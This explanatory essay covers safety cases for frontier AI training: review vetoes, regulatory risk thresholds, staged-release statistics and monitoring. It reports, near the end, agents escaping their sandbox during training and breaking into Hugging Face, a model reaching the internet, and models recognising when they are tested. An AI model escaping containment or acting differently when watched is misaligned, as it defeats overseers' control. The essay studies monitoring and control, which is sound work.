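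OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict and makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power difficult to match.

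The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only training, not internal use or public release. They recommend keeping agents' records in storage that nobody can alter, repeatedly attacking the company's own sandboxes, and tracking how often models recognise that they are in a test. If that rate exceeds a set threshold, the developer should stop. This last measure addresses an assumption that cannot be checked by running more trials.

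Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run (IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report). The managers responsible for training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Giving each reviewer a veto makes the process strict, like requiring ten clean tests, since one doubtful manager can stop a safe run. The vetoes protect against error only to the extent that the reviewers judge independently, but the reviewers all work for the company and read the same document.

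By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)). It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. Competition makes such delays harder to accept, and OpenAI has cited what it gave up by pausing in September as a reason for common standards. At the end of November, it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

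### What the law requires

*Bounding the Black Box* argues that no major regulatory framework gives a number for acceptable risk or a method for verifying it. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, to assess their systems before selling them. Article 9 calls for testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the developer defines in advance. This prevents a developer from choosing the limit after seeing the result. But the Act sets no failure rate, sample size or confidence level, so it treats a threshold met with a 95 percent upper bound the same as one met with a bare estimate from 50 trials.

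The legal scholars the paper cites add that most developers assess their own compliance. A developer that chooses the threshold, the test population and the grader can satisfy such a rule with very little evidence.

The main federal framework in the United States is voluntary. In it, the standards agency NIST asks organisations to define how much risk they will tolerate before they measure it, but lets them choose the amount. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI requires measures that reflect the severity and probability of harm, but it also gives no figures.

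A legal limit on the failure rate alone would not fix this. If the law set a limit of 1 in 1,000 without a confidence level, a developer could get a bad filter through by testing it on 100 requests. If the law set both but did not specify the reference distribution, the developer could choose easy requests. An audit rule would need at least the items in the filter's certificate, and regulators would have to decide the first two of those items themselves.

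### Release as a longer test

A company can also release a system in stages and use each stage as a further test. OpenAI moves its models from isolated research environments to its own staff and then to the public, and it gave a few testers access to Astra's most dangerous functions first. Early users send real requests, and far more of them than testers can write. With an e-process, the team can keep updating its running score from the test during the release, as long as the system stays the same and someone checks the outcomes.

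Each expansion still carries risk. If one stage has no failures and the next is twice as large, a system just inside the rule-of-three bound would fail about six times in the larger stage. If the next stage is ten times as large, it would fail about 30 times. The size of the first stage doesn't change these numbers, because a larger first stage gives a tighter bound but also leads to a proportionally larger second stage. Expanding slowly reduces the number of failures at each step but never brings it close to zero.

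Monitoring limits the damage from those failures if it detects them quickly enough. OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack with its newer monitors in place. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay of one known incident is weak evidence about unknown ones, since the engineers knew what they were looking for. A live case in September is more convincing. Within 15 minutes, the monitors flagged a model that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

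Those response times help against an attack that takes a day, but not if a model gives someone the missing step for a biological weapon in a single answer, because nobody can take the answer back. If one failure would be catastrophic, the company can't learn the failure rate by waiting for failures. Suppose it wants at most a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe over the product's life. To show this at 95 percent confidence using only trials without a failure, it would need about 300 times as many trials as the product will ever have uses.

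OpenAI chooses which risks its Preparedness Framework covers partly by whether the harm would be instantaneous or irreversible. For those risks, most of the evidence has to come before release, from tests in which a failure can do no damage, such as those that use simulated targets or harmless substitutes for dangerous substances. The certificate therefore also depends on how well these targets and substitutes represent the real danger.
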